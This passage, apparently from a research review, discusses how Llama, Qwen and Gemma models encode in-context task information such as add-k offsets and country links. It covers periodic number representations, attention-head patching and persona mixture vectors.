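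Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) predict in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* that information about a task concentrates in a few directions when the tasks vary in only a few ways. Both the line and Llama's six directions fit that prediction. But Llama spreads the offset over six directions even though add-k tasks vary in only one way, so the number of hidden parameters in a task is a poor guide to the shape of the representation.

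### Where could the period of 10 come from?

Tokenization alone can't explain the difference. According to Hu and colleagues, the Llama models give every number below 100 its own token, which includes all the offsets and all but one of the inputs. They don't say how Llama tokenizes answers from 100 to 130. The small model also gives each number its own token, so this isn't enough to produce a period of 10.

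The training data is a more likely cause. In the small model's data, nothing marks 10 as special. The model receives "14" and "24" as two unrelated tokens, with nothing to show that they share a last digit. If researchers wrote the same numbers in base 7, the model would train in the same way. Llama's training text, however, is full of decimal numbers, including prices, dates and sums, in which the last digit often matters.

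Studies of ordinary addition found similar codes in other pretrained models. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that these models use low-frequency features to approximate the size of the answer and high-frequency features to determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models add by a version of the Clock method.

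Llama's code for offsets may come from its code for numbers. If x and y both lie on a circle with a period of 10, then y − x also lies on a circle with that period, by the formulas for subtracting angles. The model wouldn't have to learn a new code for offsets while reading the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch on addition. The models trained from scratch used only slow waves and were less accurate, but giving them pretrained number embeddings restored their accuracy. This supports the idea that the fast waves come from pretraining. The small add-k model with 32 offsets is a partial exception, because it separated odd from even, the fastest wave possible for whole numbers, without pretraining. Training an add-k model that starts with Llama's number embeddings, reduced to 128 dimensions, would show whether those embeddings also produce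 a period of 10.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, only one of the three most important heads has clear waves. The other two behave differently for offsets of 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. Hu and colleagues conjecture that Qwen differs from Llama in this way because it writes numbers digit by digit. Qwen's signals from individual examples are also sometimes off by exactly 10 or 20, as expected if the model had the last digit right but the tens digit wrong. The reported intervals may be approximate, but they don't quite fit this explanation, since the tens digit changes between 9 and 10, not between 10 and 11. Qwen and Llama also differ in their training data, so a fair test would compare two models that differ only in how they split numbers into tokens.

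### Smaller models and other tasks

The offset is much harder to localise in Qwen. Its top three heads give only 29% accuracy, compared with 91% for ordinary prompts, and even the best selection of about 210 heads gives only 34%. Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version are much closer to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In both, three heads in layer 14 carry most of the offset. Hu and colleagues show the same six periods for the instruction-tuned version and describe Llama-3.2-3B as similar.

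In these smaller Llama models, the inserted vectors work better than the examples. Llama-3.2-3B answers 64% of ordinary prompts correctly, but 95% when the examples are replaced with an inserted vector equal to five times the average output of a single head. The same change raises the instruction-tuned version from 50% to 78%. The models can therefore add the offset more reliably than their ordinary answers suggest. On individual prompts, the signal may be too weak or noisy, and averaging over 100 prompts removes much of the noise.

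Hong and colleagues' results on two-step geography questions suggest that model size can matter more on other tasks. In Gemma-2-27B, patching one pair of heads brought the capital of the other prompt's country into the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time. Gemma-2-2B had pairs of heads with a similar role, but their effects were much weaker and their activations grouped less cleanly by country. The smaller model was also poor at the task. With 20 examples, its accuracy ranged from 23% for naming a landmark's calling code to 72% for going from a city to a capital.

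Hong and colleagues conjecture that larger models have more specialised components. Their comparison of two models is weak evidence for such a trend, and they report only one type of patching experiment on the smaller model. The smaller model's heads may look noisy because it often fails to identify the country. Comparing the models only on questions that both answer correctly would help to separate these explanations. Size can't be the only factor, because the two-layer add-k models have very orderly task vectors.

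The 27-billion-parameter model also shows a gap between representing a concept and using it. With only a few examples, the activations were partly grouped by country, but patching them had little effect on the answer until the prompt included more examples. Geography prompts require more inference than add-k prompts, because the model must infer both that the country is the relevant link and that the answer should be its capital.

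Yan and colleagues tested 12 pretrained models on word tasks, and the task vectors generally described the activations best in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the heads that carry the offset are also near the middle, in layers 13 and 15 of 32.

In a further experiment, Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three invented personas and asked for another statement. They expressed the model's activation as a mixture of three persona vectors. Each persona had a weight of about one third when the model saw no statements, and the correct persona's weight rose to 0.95 after 128. They couldn't calculate the exact Bayesian probabilities for this experiment, so they treat the result as qualitative evidence that the weights track the model's belief.

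Personas and word tasks have no numerical order, so these experiments can't show whether a hidden number lies on a line or a circle. Researchers could try the same method on add-k prompts in Llama, with an offset of 1 in some examples and 7 in others. They could then check whether the activation is a mixture of the vectors for 1 and 7 or moves towards the vector for an offset in between.
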